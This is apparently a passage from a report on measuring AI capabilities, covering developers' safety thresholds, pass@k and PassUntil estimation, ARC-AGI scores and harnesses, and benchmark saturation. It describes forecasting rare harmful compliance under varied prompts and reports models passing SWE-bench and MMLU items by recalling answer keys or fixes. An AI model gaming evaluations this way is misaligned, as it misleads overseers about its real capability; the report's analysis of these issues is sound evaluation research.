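Google DeepMind has the most explicit early-warning system of the three companies. Its "alert thresholds" are meant to go off if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model sets one off, the company estimates how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response. It may also test more often, or move the alert threshold, if rapid progress has made its "safety buffer" too small. In April 2026 it added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for less severe risks. The company sensibly bases the margin on how much a model might improve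 between tests, but its framework doesn't give the margin's size in points, computing power or months.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. Reaching High can therefore serve as a warning that Critical may be next, but the gap between them is defined only in words. For cyberattacks, High includes automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", while Critical includes developing working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

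The companies also differ in when they test:

- Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six in October 2024, to avoid rushed evaluations. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable models that it releases and for internal models that pose significantly greater risks.
- Google DeepMind does a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. It repeats the assessment for later versions only if they have gained enough capability to undermine its earlier conclusion about risk.
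- OpenAI publishes its findings with each frontier release, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

Google DeepMind relies partly on general benchmark scores to decide whether a version has gained enough capability to need an assessment. If those scores are on a plateau, the company could miss a real gain and skip a necessary assessment.

### A trigger based on the rate of progress

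For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold that doesn't require anyone to define a dangerous score. It is crossed when a model causes AI progress to run at least five times faster than its earlier trend for at least three months. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number:

rate = (new model's score − older model's score) / time between their releases

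The trigger goes off if this rate is at least five times the baseline and the two releases are at least three months apart. The baseline has to come from a fixed period, because if the researchers kept updating it, steady acceleration would raise it too, and the trigger might never go off.

The factor of five comes from OpenAI's framework, which describes a model that, for several months, achieves a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. Doubling the rate for a year adds 12 months of progress. Five times the normal rate adds the same amount in three months, because it produces 15 months of progress instead of three.

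Anterola and colleagues tried the rule on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. It scored 161, against 145 for Opus 4.5, which had come out 134 days earlier, so the score rose at a rate of 43.6 points a year. Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had risen by the same 16 points in 357 days, or 16.4 points a year. The ratio of the two rates is 2.66, so Mythos did not cross the threshold, which would have required a score of about 175.

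The researchers read these scores off a published document, and the baseline depends on only two models. If each score could be wrong by one point, the ratio could be anywhere from 2.1 to 3.4, so a fixed interval between tests covered more than twice as much progress as it had during the baseline period. The whole range is below five but above two, which is the factor in Anthropic's own threshold. Mythos didn't necessarily cross that threshold, because it also requires that automated research plausibly caused much of the acceleration.

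A trigger based on rates also has weaknesses. A model could become dangerous while progress stays on trend, which is one reason to keep a separate threshold for misuse. Anterola and colleagues propose basing that threshold on expected harm. The rate trigger also reacts late, because the progress it measures took place before the new model was available to speed up research. It still relies on benchmark scores, so a threshold effect shared by several benchmarks could set it off or keep it from going off. Combining many tests reduces that risk. A company could also delay a release to make its progress look slower.

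### The case for fixing a line in advance

Even with a perfectly smooth score, a company has to decide at some point whether to release a model. If it has already published a threshold, it will find a release harder to justify to itself when the model is finished and competitors are close behind. Anthropic says its thresholds had this effect internally. To meet its own standard, it developed classifiers that block dangerous biological and chemical content, and it put that standard into effect in May 2025.

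A threshold is less likely to hold under pressure if the company can rewrite it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

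Anthropic has changed individual thresholds as well. In April 2026 it acknowledged that, read literally, its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons already applied to many models, which gave "significant help" to people working on such weapons. It said this reading didn't match the risks the policy was meant to address. In May it revised the threshold to cover models that can stand in for scarce world-class specialists. Between April and July, Anthropic made its threshold for AI research harder to reach. Progress now has to be twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has observed without significant help from AI.

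A company may have good reasons for each change, since a badly worded threshold can force it to spend effort on the wrong risk. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has corrected a poor definition or made room for its next model. Anterola and colleagues want companies to share minimum thresholds and a common way of measuring them, so that independent auditors could check.

A company can also act before it is sure that a model has crossed a safety threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had Critical cyber capabilities (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). It immediately required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described stricter isolation for Astra's training and testing jobs, many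 of which remained paused until they met the new requirements. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, partly because of a separate security incident. On 1 September, according to PyTorchKR's summary of *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

OpenAI acted on its doubts and had the extra monitoring in place 25 days before it announced that conclusion. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI would have lost time and money if Astra had turned out to be below the threshold. But waiting for proof would have meant running a model with Critical cyber capabilities under weaker safeguards for those weeks.

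## Rare success and untapped ability behind scores near zero

A model that fails a task 50 times in a row may still be able to do it. If the attempts are independent and each has a chance p of passing, the chance of no passes is (1 − p)^50. That falls to 5% when p is 5.8%, so 50 failures rule out only pass rates above 5.8% with 95% confidence. With more attempts, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of attempts, or 0.3% after 1,000 failures and 0.003% after 100,000.

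A model can improve greatly while staying below this limit. If a model passes 0.01% of the time and its successor passes 1% of the time, the pass rate has risen a hundredfold, but the successor still has a 61% chance of scoring zero in 50 attempts. On the item response curve, a model ten units below an item's difficulty passes 0.005% of the time, and one five units below passes 0.7% of the time. The five-unit improvement multiplies the pass rate by almost 150 but adds less than one point to the score.

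More attempts will eventually reveal a rare success. They may not help if the model has the ability but the prompt, tools or computing budget don't bring it out. In that case the evaluator has to change the conditions of the test.

### Counting successes over many attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at an item succeeds. For an item with pass rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

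| Pass rate per attempt | pass@100 | pass@10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 10% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Allowing more attempts lowers the threshold. A model with an even chance of passing an item within 100 attempts has only a 0.7% chance of passing on a single attempt, so allowing 100 attempts makes the item about five log-odds units easier. Weak models that all scored near zero may spread out, while stronger models bunch up at 100%.

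In practice the evaluator doesn't know p. The usual method is to run n attempts, count the passes, c, and work out what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains at least one pass:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 2 passes in 100 attempts, the estimate of pass@10 is 19%. With no passes, the estimate is zero for every k, even if more attempts would have produced a pass.

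### Sampling until the model succeeds

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) varied the number of attempts with each item's difficulty. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers until the model has passed r times, where r is 1 or 2, and estimates the pass rate as r/K, where K is the number of attempts. They usually gave up after 100,000 attempts. Easy items need only a few samples, which leaves more computation for the hard ones.

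The estimate is biased upward when r is this small. If the true pass rate is 1% and the evaluator stops at the first pass, occasional early passes give very high estimates, which raise the average estimate to about 4.7%. Stopping at the second pass reduces the average to 1.9%. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) as the estimate, with r of at least 2, would remove the bias.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, on different mixtures of text and code. Small models that would score zero on an ordinary test had pass rates of around 1 in 100,000, and these rates rose steadily with size. From the scaling law for loss, the researchers derived a formula for the pass rate of a model with N parameters:

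pass rate = e^(−c × N^−α)

where c and α are positive constants for each task. They fitted it to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the pass rates of the 2.4-billion-parameter models. These are the predictions they got by fitting each item separately:

| Task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), first series | 5.99% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% |
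| Date Understanding, second series | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Emoji Movie, second series | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The paper's abstract highlights the first row, where the prediction was off by 0.05% of the actual value. The prediction was off by 19% on Emoji Movie, which involves guessing a film from emojis and is the one of the three tasks that researchers usually cite as an emergent ability. The largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest, so these predictions extrapolated only a short way.

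PassUntil addresses Jason Wei's objection that smooth metrics give credit for answers nobody wants, because it counts only fully correct answers. It still finds gradual improvement where scores on a normal test would stay at zero.

On five of eight BIG-Bench tasks that ask a model to pick up deliberately odd patterns from examples, pass rates accelerated relative to the formula's prediction. On the other three, the smallest models had no passes even in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues proved that a chain of steps can't cause this acceleration if each step follows the formula. The easy steps improve quickly at first, but the slowest step eventually limits the whole chain, so growth slows. They suggested that a model may have several internal mechanisms for the same task, with a faster-improving one taking over at larger sizes. A curve based on two such mechanisms fitted the data better,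 but it also has more adjustable parameters, and the researchers called their test of the idea superficial. If they are right, a forecast based on a small model's rare successes could be much too low.

A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), describes PassUntil as one of several ways to predict emergent abilities, alongside simpler proxy tasks that correlate with the ability of interest. The survey reports that these abilities are harder to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable. PassUntil doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, where guessing produces far more passes than a small model's real ability does. It is also impractical for long agent tasks, since 100,000 attempts at a single item would cost $100,000 at a dollar per run.

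### Estimates from milestones and expert help

Researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Mary Phuong, proposed two methods for testing agents that need fewer runs. The first divides a task into milestones, starts the agent at each one in turn, and multiplies the success rates. If a task has four milestones and the agent gets from each to the next 10% of the time, it completes the whole task once in 10,000 runs on average. With 100 short runs from each starting point, the evaluator would see about ten successes per milestone and could estimate the overall rate from 400 short runs.

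In the second method, expert best-of-N, the agent proposes N actions at a difficult moment and a human expert picks the best one. The evaluator then reduces the estimated success rate to account for the expert's help. In a simple version, each choice from ten proposals divides the rate by ten, so a run that needed three choices would give an estimated success rate of 1 in 1,000.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark et al., 2024) compared estimates from the milestone method and expert best-of-N with agents' true success rates. Both methods gave less noisy estimates than running the whole task, but the estimates were biased. The milestone method underestimated success on many realistic tasks, and expert best-of-N underestimated it on all of them, by a larger margin.

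The milestone method assumes that an agent has to pass every milestone in order, but the agent may find another route. Multiplying averages also gives a wrong estimate if successes bunch together, as GPT-5.4's did in MacAgentBench. The correction for expert help assumes that only one of the ten proposals at each choice would have worked. If five would have worked at each of the three choices, the agent's unaided chance was 1 in 8, not 1 in 1,000.

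### Forecasts from the most extreme cases

Success can be rare because it depends on an unusual prompt. A model that refuses nearly every request for harmful information may comply once in a thousand tries with one wording and once in twenty with another. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict how the worst of many thousands of queries would perform, using only a few hundred:

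1. For each query in the small set, measure the probability p that the model's answer shows the behaviour.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest p and convert each to a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. Fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of how rare they are.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the worst query by the same factor. If the worst query in 100 has a p of 0.1% and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 0.5%, the forecast is 1.7% for the worst in 10,000 and 4.4% for the worst in 100,000.

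Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the score of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the queries, did worse. It underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the top ten.

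Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same answer. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted any answer that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst query would work more than half the time.

The forecast depends on ten queries, so a different sample could give a different line. It also assumes that future queries will resemble the ones in the sample. Jones and colleagues point out that real attackers adapt their queries to the model, which the method does not account for.

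### Fine-tuning as an early warning

Drawing more samples from a model tests it only under the conditions the evaluator has already chosen, but fine-tuning changes those conditions. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning to forecast when an ability would appear with prompting alone.

The researchers assume that performance on a task stays at its starting level until a model's pretraining loss falls to some critical value, and then rises linearly as the loss falls further. Fine-tuning on more examples moves the critical value to a higher loss, which weaker models can reach. The researchers fine-tuned many small models on different amounts of data and fitted a curve to show how the critical value moved. They then extended the curve to almost no data to estimate the loss at which the ability would appear in a model given only a few examples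 in its prompt.

In some cases, they could tell whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability. A developer that quadruples its training compute every year would get a year's warning. All-or-nothing scoring can cause much longer lags, which reached a factor of 400 in the earlier example of a 20-step task.

Fine-tuning may teach a model a new ability instead of bringing out an old one. The difference doesn't matter for this forecast, as long as the shift is regular, because the forecast is about models without fine-tuning. The possibility is a stronger objection when an evaluator fine-tunes a model, sees its score rise from zero to 80%, and concludes that it had the ability all along.

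### ARC-AGI's years near the floor

The ARC-AGI tests are the best-known case of AI systems scoring at the bottom of the scale for years. François Chollet introduced the first test in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, recounts their history in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the tasks by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations.

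Language models did far worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024. Specialized systems improved faster, and the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 competition, according to ARC Prize (2024). In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power.

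ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but each task takes a person about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The winning entry in that year's competition scored 24% at $0.20 per task (*ARC Prize 2025* technical report, 2026). On 4 December 2026, the foundation announced that four teams had passed 85%, with the best at 91.25% (Faisal 2026, in *ARC Prize 2026*).

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. Every game had to be one that at least two of ten members of the public could finish on first sight. These are the best scores among leading models on the private games under the foundation's standard conditions:

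| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The July score comes from Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, and the September score from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### How much of the jump came from the floor

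Differences between models near the bottom of this scale mean very little. A typical game has five levels, and the last counts five times as much as the first. Completing the first level of one game as efficiently as a person adds 0.12 percentage points to the total score across 55 games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, a difference equal to completing about two first levels that efficiently.

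Inefficient play also lowers the score. For each completed level, the score is

level score = (actions a person needs / actions the model needs)²

with a limit on the credit for beating the human figure. A model that completed every level in twice as many actions as a person would get 25%, and one that needed five times as many would get 4%. A very low score could therefore come from a model that solves every game slowly. That doesn't seem to be what happened. ARC Prize observed that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do, so the low scores probably came mainly from levels the models never solved.

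The order of the levels matters more, because a player who gets stuck on one level can't reach the next. Suppose that a model has the same chance of completing each level it reaches and plays as efficiently as a person:

| Chance of completing each level | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 4% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 70% | 30% |
| 90% | 69% |

On these assumptions, the best model's chance of completing a level rose from about 7% in March to 42% in July and 88% in September. Each increase is about 2.3 units on the scale of the item response curve, although the score rose by 7 points the first time and 55 the second. So the floor can explain why the second gain looked so much larger than the first. It can't explain why the second gain took about two months when the first took about four, or why the total gain was so large. The calculation is rough, because later levels are harder and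 the models come from different developers.

### The same model in different software

A harness is the software around a model that passes it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public ARC-AGI-3 games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers hadn't seen. In one variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one that contained a hand-crafted strategy. In another game, BP35, it scored 0% both ways. The TR87 result shows that the model could read the screen and make the right moves, but the people who wrote the harness had done some of the problem-solving.

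ARC Prize compared two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra, neither of which contains strategy for the games. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, a "provider adapter", also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
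| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,000) | 98.4% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

The amount of reasoning greatly affects the score with the standard harness but hardly affects it with the adapter, perhaps because the model no longer has to reconstruct its earlier thinking at every move. The gap in scores between the two setups remained in December, when GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with an adapter, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%.

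The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. The adapter added 37 points to Astra's best score, but the best score under the foundation's standard conditions had already risen 55 points since July, and that gain came with a new model.

Earlier models may also have had more ability than their official scores suggested. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score on the public games was 13.3%, but with Schema and the same weights it scored 95.4%. There are good reasons to discount the higher figure. Zeng and colleagues reported it themselves, anyone building a harness can study the public games, and they reran every game that scored below 80 with a higher reasoning setting and kept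 the better result. The public games are also easier than the private ones. Still, these advantages are unlikely to explain the whole 82-point gain, and the July model could probably have achieved some of what looked like new ability in September.

### Whether money bought the scores

Extra computing power clearly helped o3 in 2024, though it took 172 times as much to gain 12 points. It had helped much less earlier that year, when ARC Prize ran a second leaderboard that allowed large commercial models and 1,000 times the main competition's computing budget. Progress on the second leaderboard was about the same as in the main competition.

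On ARC-AGI-2, the startup Poetiq scored 75% on the public tasks in December 2025 by running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with its own prompts and code. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) gives the cost as just under $8 per task. That is about 40 times what the competition winner had spent per task to score 24%, although the two were tested on different sets of tasks.

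By the end of 2026, high scores no longer required high spending. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.2% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard in 12 hours on four modest graphics processors, without internet access. In the Astra results, the most accurate setting with the standard harness was also the cheapest, and the adapter cut costs further. Spending more per task can produce a score before cheaper systems reach it, but it explains little of the rise on ARC-AGI-3.

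Astra still cost much more than people. Its run at maximum effort with the standard harness cost about $470 per game, assuming ARC Prize ran each of the 55 private games once. Human testers cost about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

### Training aimed at the test

The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that developers' models were trained on a great deal of material like its first two tests, whether or not the developers intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI tasks use that colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. Private tasks can lose their value even if they stay secret. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked, after which little in the private tasks is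 new to the model.

In the 2026 competition, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. It is thousands of times smaller than leading language models, yet it beat the previous year's winning score of 24%. The result shows that a score this high doesn't require broad ability and suggests that specialized training can be enough, though larger models may have reached their scores differently.

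The foundation deliberately made ARC-AGI-3's private games harder than the public ones and different from them. Developers could still train on invented games of the same general type. Frieder's system didn't train on the test games, but one version used reinforcement learning on recordings of earlier play. Readers can't tell from the scores alone how much of this kind of practice a commercial model has had.

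### What new ability has to explain

The strongest sign of a new ability on ARC-AGI-1 is that language models that don't reason before answering never caught up. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, they still did poorly on the 2019 test in March 2026, despite years of growth in size and training data. If the low scores had mainly hidden steady progress, these models' scores should have risen by now. Scores rose because developers introduced a different way of training and running models in late 2024.

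ARC-AGI-2 is the hardest of the three to interpret because reasoning models, larger budgets, better software around the models and practice on similar puzzles all arrived within the same 20 months. Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than any single one.

The case for new ability is stronger on ARC-AGI-3, because the official scores come from private games and a harness that contains no strategy. ARC Prize examined recordings of Astra's play and found that the model invented a compact notation for the state of each game and used it to plan several moves ahead. With the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize calls this a step change in capability. The size of the change is uncertain, though, because the scale exaggerates gains in the middle of its range and the Schema results imply that the previous model could already do much of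 this with help.

### The lucky success in thousands

For someone who needs one reliable answer, a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts can't do the task. But capability depends on the number of attempts allowed, and some users can make many. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests can generate 10,000 programs and keep one that passes, which gives a 63% chance of success. A patient who asks for a diagnosis has no such test and couldn't pick out the right answer from 9,999 wrong ones. Pass@k measures how useful a model is only for people who can easily recognize a success.

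A rare success may also be no better than chance. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, a player who presses buttons at random completes the opening level once in 355 attempts, so a model that completed it once in 1,000 would have shown no understanding of the game. Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles are very common words from Emoji Movie because a model could produce those titles by chance. Marking errors also make rare successes unreliable. If a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and the marker wrongly accepts 1 in 10,000 of its failures, ten out of eleven recorded passes are false.

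A single pass is therefore weak evidence. A success rate above chance that rises steadily over several models is much stronger evidence, because guessing doesn't improve with scale. Hu and colleagues used such rates to predict the next model's score, though an ordinary test would have recorded them as zero.

For harmful behaviour, even an isolated success can matter. If one query in a million gets a dangerous answer, a company that handles a billion queries will give about a thousand dangerous answers. Jones and colleagues caution that evaluators who search for such failures by optimizing the prompt can find cases so rare that no user would ever encounter them. The relevant number is the failure rate multiplied by how often people will try such queries.

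## Scores near the top

A large gain in capability may add little to the score near the top of a benchmark's scale, as it may near the bottom. On the item response curve, a model three units above an item's difficulty passes 95.3% of the time, and a model six units above it passes 99.8%. That improvement cuts the failure rate from about 1 in 21 to 1 in 400 but adds only 4.5 points.

A benchmark becomes less informative as fewer of its items remain hard for models, as happened with METR's suite of long tasks in early 2026. But scores often level off well below 100%, and faulty marking may be the reason.

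### Mistakes in the answer key

Scores on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), every leading model since 2024 has scored between 88% and 93%, and AI companies have stopped reporting the results.

When scores are near the top, many of the remaining errors are faults in the test itself. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions are faulty, based on 14 experts' checks of 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects. Some questions are unclear, some have no right option or several, and some have the wrong answer in the key. One logic question accepts (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C but rejects F ∧ L ∧ ¬C, which is the same formula without the parentheses.

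In virology, 57% of the questions checked were faulty. Ten leading models of the time scored 55–60% on the subject as a whole but 86–93% on the sound questions. Someone who saw only the overall scores would have badly underestimated what the models knew.

Lee concludes that a model can't score much above 93% on MMLU without cheating. The limit is a little higher than that, because a model can match a faulty key by luck or, when two options are right, by choosing the one the key lists. A model that got every sound question right and matched the key on a quarter of the faulty ones would score 95%. Gema and colleagues found that some models did at least as well on faulty questions in law and formal logic as on sound ones, which may mean that the models had memorized the key.

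### A plateau below the ceiling

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An AI agent edits the code, and this patch passes if the project's tests then succeed. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) asks whether the models or the dataset caused the slowdown.

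OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). The most common fault was a test that required details missing from the problem description. For one problem, the test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution fails if the programmer gave the function another name. If the 82 faulty problems were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models would already have been close to it.

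But scores kept rising. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% on 1 September. That is 485 passes out of 500, so at least 67 of those passes must have been on problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered faulty.

Some of these passes come from recalling training data. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. Every model OpenAI probed could reproduce the human-written fix or the exact wording for some problems.

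Models could have passed other faulty problems through skill, because a good programmer can sometimes infer an unstated requirement from the surrounding code. *Section 6*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's gains on SWE-bench held up however strictly Anthropic filtered out problems it might have memorized. That result covers only one model, so it doesn't establish how others passed the faulty problems.

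OpenAI initially recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. On its 731 public tasks, leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Subtracting that share from 100% doesn't give the ceiling, because some broken tasks don't lower the score. For 9.4% of the tasks, human reviewers most often said the main fault was tests that check too little, which let incomplete solutions pass.

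### How many benchmarks are saturated

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that the best scores are close to the maximum. If the top systems are indistinguishable at lower scores, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated, and better models may spread the scores out again.

They measured saturation on 60 language-model benchmarks by comparing the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

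R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had a high index, defined as at least 0.7, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

These numbers depend heavily on how the researchers estimate the noise. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they calculate the standard error as if a test with n items had only √n. On a 500-item test where the best model scores 79% and the fifth best 76%, this gives an index of 0.94, or "very high" saturation. Using all 500 items would give 0.27, which counts as low. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full item counts for all 60 benchmarks, the ranking of benchmarks stayed similar (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% remained in the same category.

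The index also takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish a benchmark that models have nearly solved from one where progress has stalled at a lower score. "Nearly half" is a reasonable estimate of the share of benchmarks whose top models score close together, but it doesn't mean that models have mastered that many.

Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The trend with age wasn't statistically significant on its own, but age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers considered all the factors together. The effect of size is partly built into the index, since a larger test has a smaller standard error. Keeping the questions private made no detectable difference, though only four of the benchmarks were private.

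### Leaders that a test can't rank

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) examines which problems each agent on the official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard had solved. The leaderboard's entries dated from 2023 to 2025, so its best scores were well below those in the Vals AI list. The top ten agents had all solved the same 285 problems and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 of the 500 could affect their ranking. The two leaders had each solved 396 problems, including 18 that the other had not.

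Liu and colleagues compared pairs of agents by counting the problems that only one of the two agents had solved and testing whether chance could plausibly explain the split. Agents ranked next to each other in the top thirty typically differed on 61 problems, with one agent solving one more than the other. With 61 such problems, the split would have to be about 39 to 22, a gap of 3.4 points in the total score, to be statistically significant. None of the 29 neighbouring pairs came close. On a larger version of SWE-bench, with 2,294 problems and a wider range of agents, the same test found significant differences in 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs.

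Weak tests are another source of error. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote additional tests for half of the 500 problems and used them to recheck patches from the top thirty agents. Of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, 19.78% failed the new ones. In one case, 25 patches passed because the original test used only text passwords, but they failed when the password was a number. The leading agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place.

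That drop in rank may mean little. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, reanalysed these results and found that the additional tests rejected between 10.8% and 23.2% of an agent's passing patches. These errors could change the order because their rate varied between agents by about two percentage points, while neighbouring agents' scores were typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

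Correcting the marks reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs with different scores, but removing the same share of passes at random also reversed about 8. The corrected ranking of neighbours is therefore no more trustworthy than the original. The correction did help at a coarser level, reducing the number of agents statistically tied with the leader from 23 to 5.

### Solutions better than the reference

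Dong and colleagues argue that pass/fail marking has a second fault, which more accurate tests can't fix. A pass shows that a solution was good enough, but not how far it exceeded that standard. Partial credit for unfinished tasks doesn't help either, because the leading models finish the tasks.

The researchers' main evidence comes from ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which entrants look for the best solution they can find. The contest scores divide the top ten models into three groups that differ significantly. When the researchers instead gave a pass to any run that at least matched the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests and all ten formed a single group. Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human, but the pass/fail scores did not show by how much.

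The usual remedy is a harder test, so Dong and colleagues raised the pass mark. They divided the models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later, then tried several ways of marking the same runs:

| Marking rule | Groups among the later top ten | Earlier models with zero on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Pass at the median human | 1 | 9% |
| Pass at the contest winner | 2 | 89% |
| Pass mark chosen to separate the earlier models | 1 | 0% |
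| Partial credit up to the median human | 1 | 0% |
| Six pass marks per contest | 3 | 0% |
| Credit above the median human | 3 | 0% |

Requiring a model to match the contest winner separates some of the newest models but gives 41 of the 46 earlier ones a zero. A single pass mark distinguishes only between models that perform near it, and raising the mark shifts that range of performance without widening it.

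With only 40 contests, the evidence for three groups is weaker than for at least two. The researchers also had to reconstruct some release dates, but the result was the same for the 32 later models whose dates they could verify. The experiment covers a higher pass mark on the same tasks, whereas a new version of a benchmark usually adds tasks too.

### A score with room at the top

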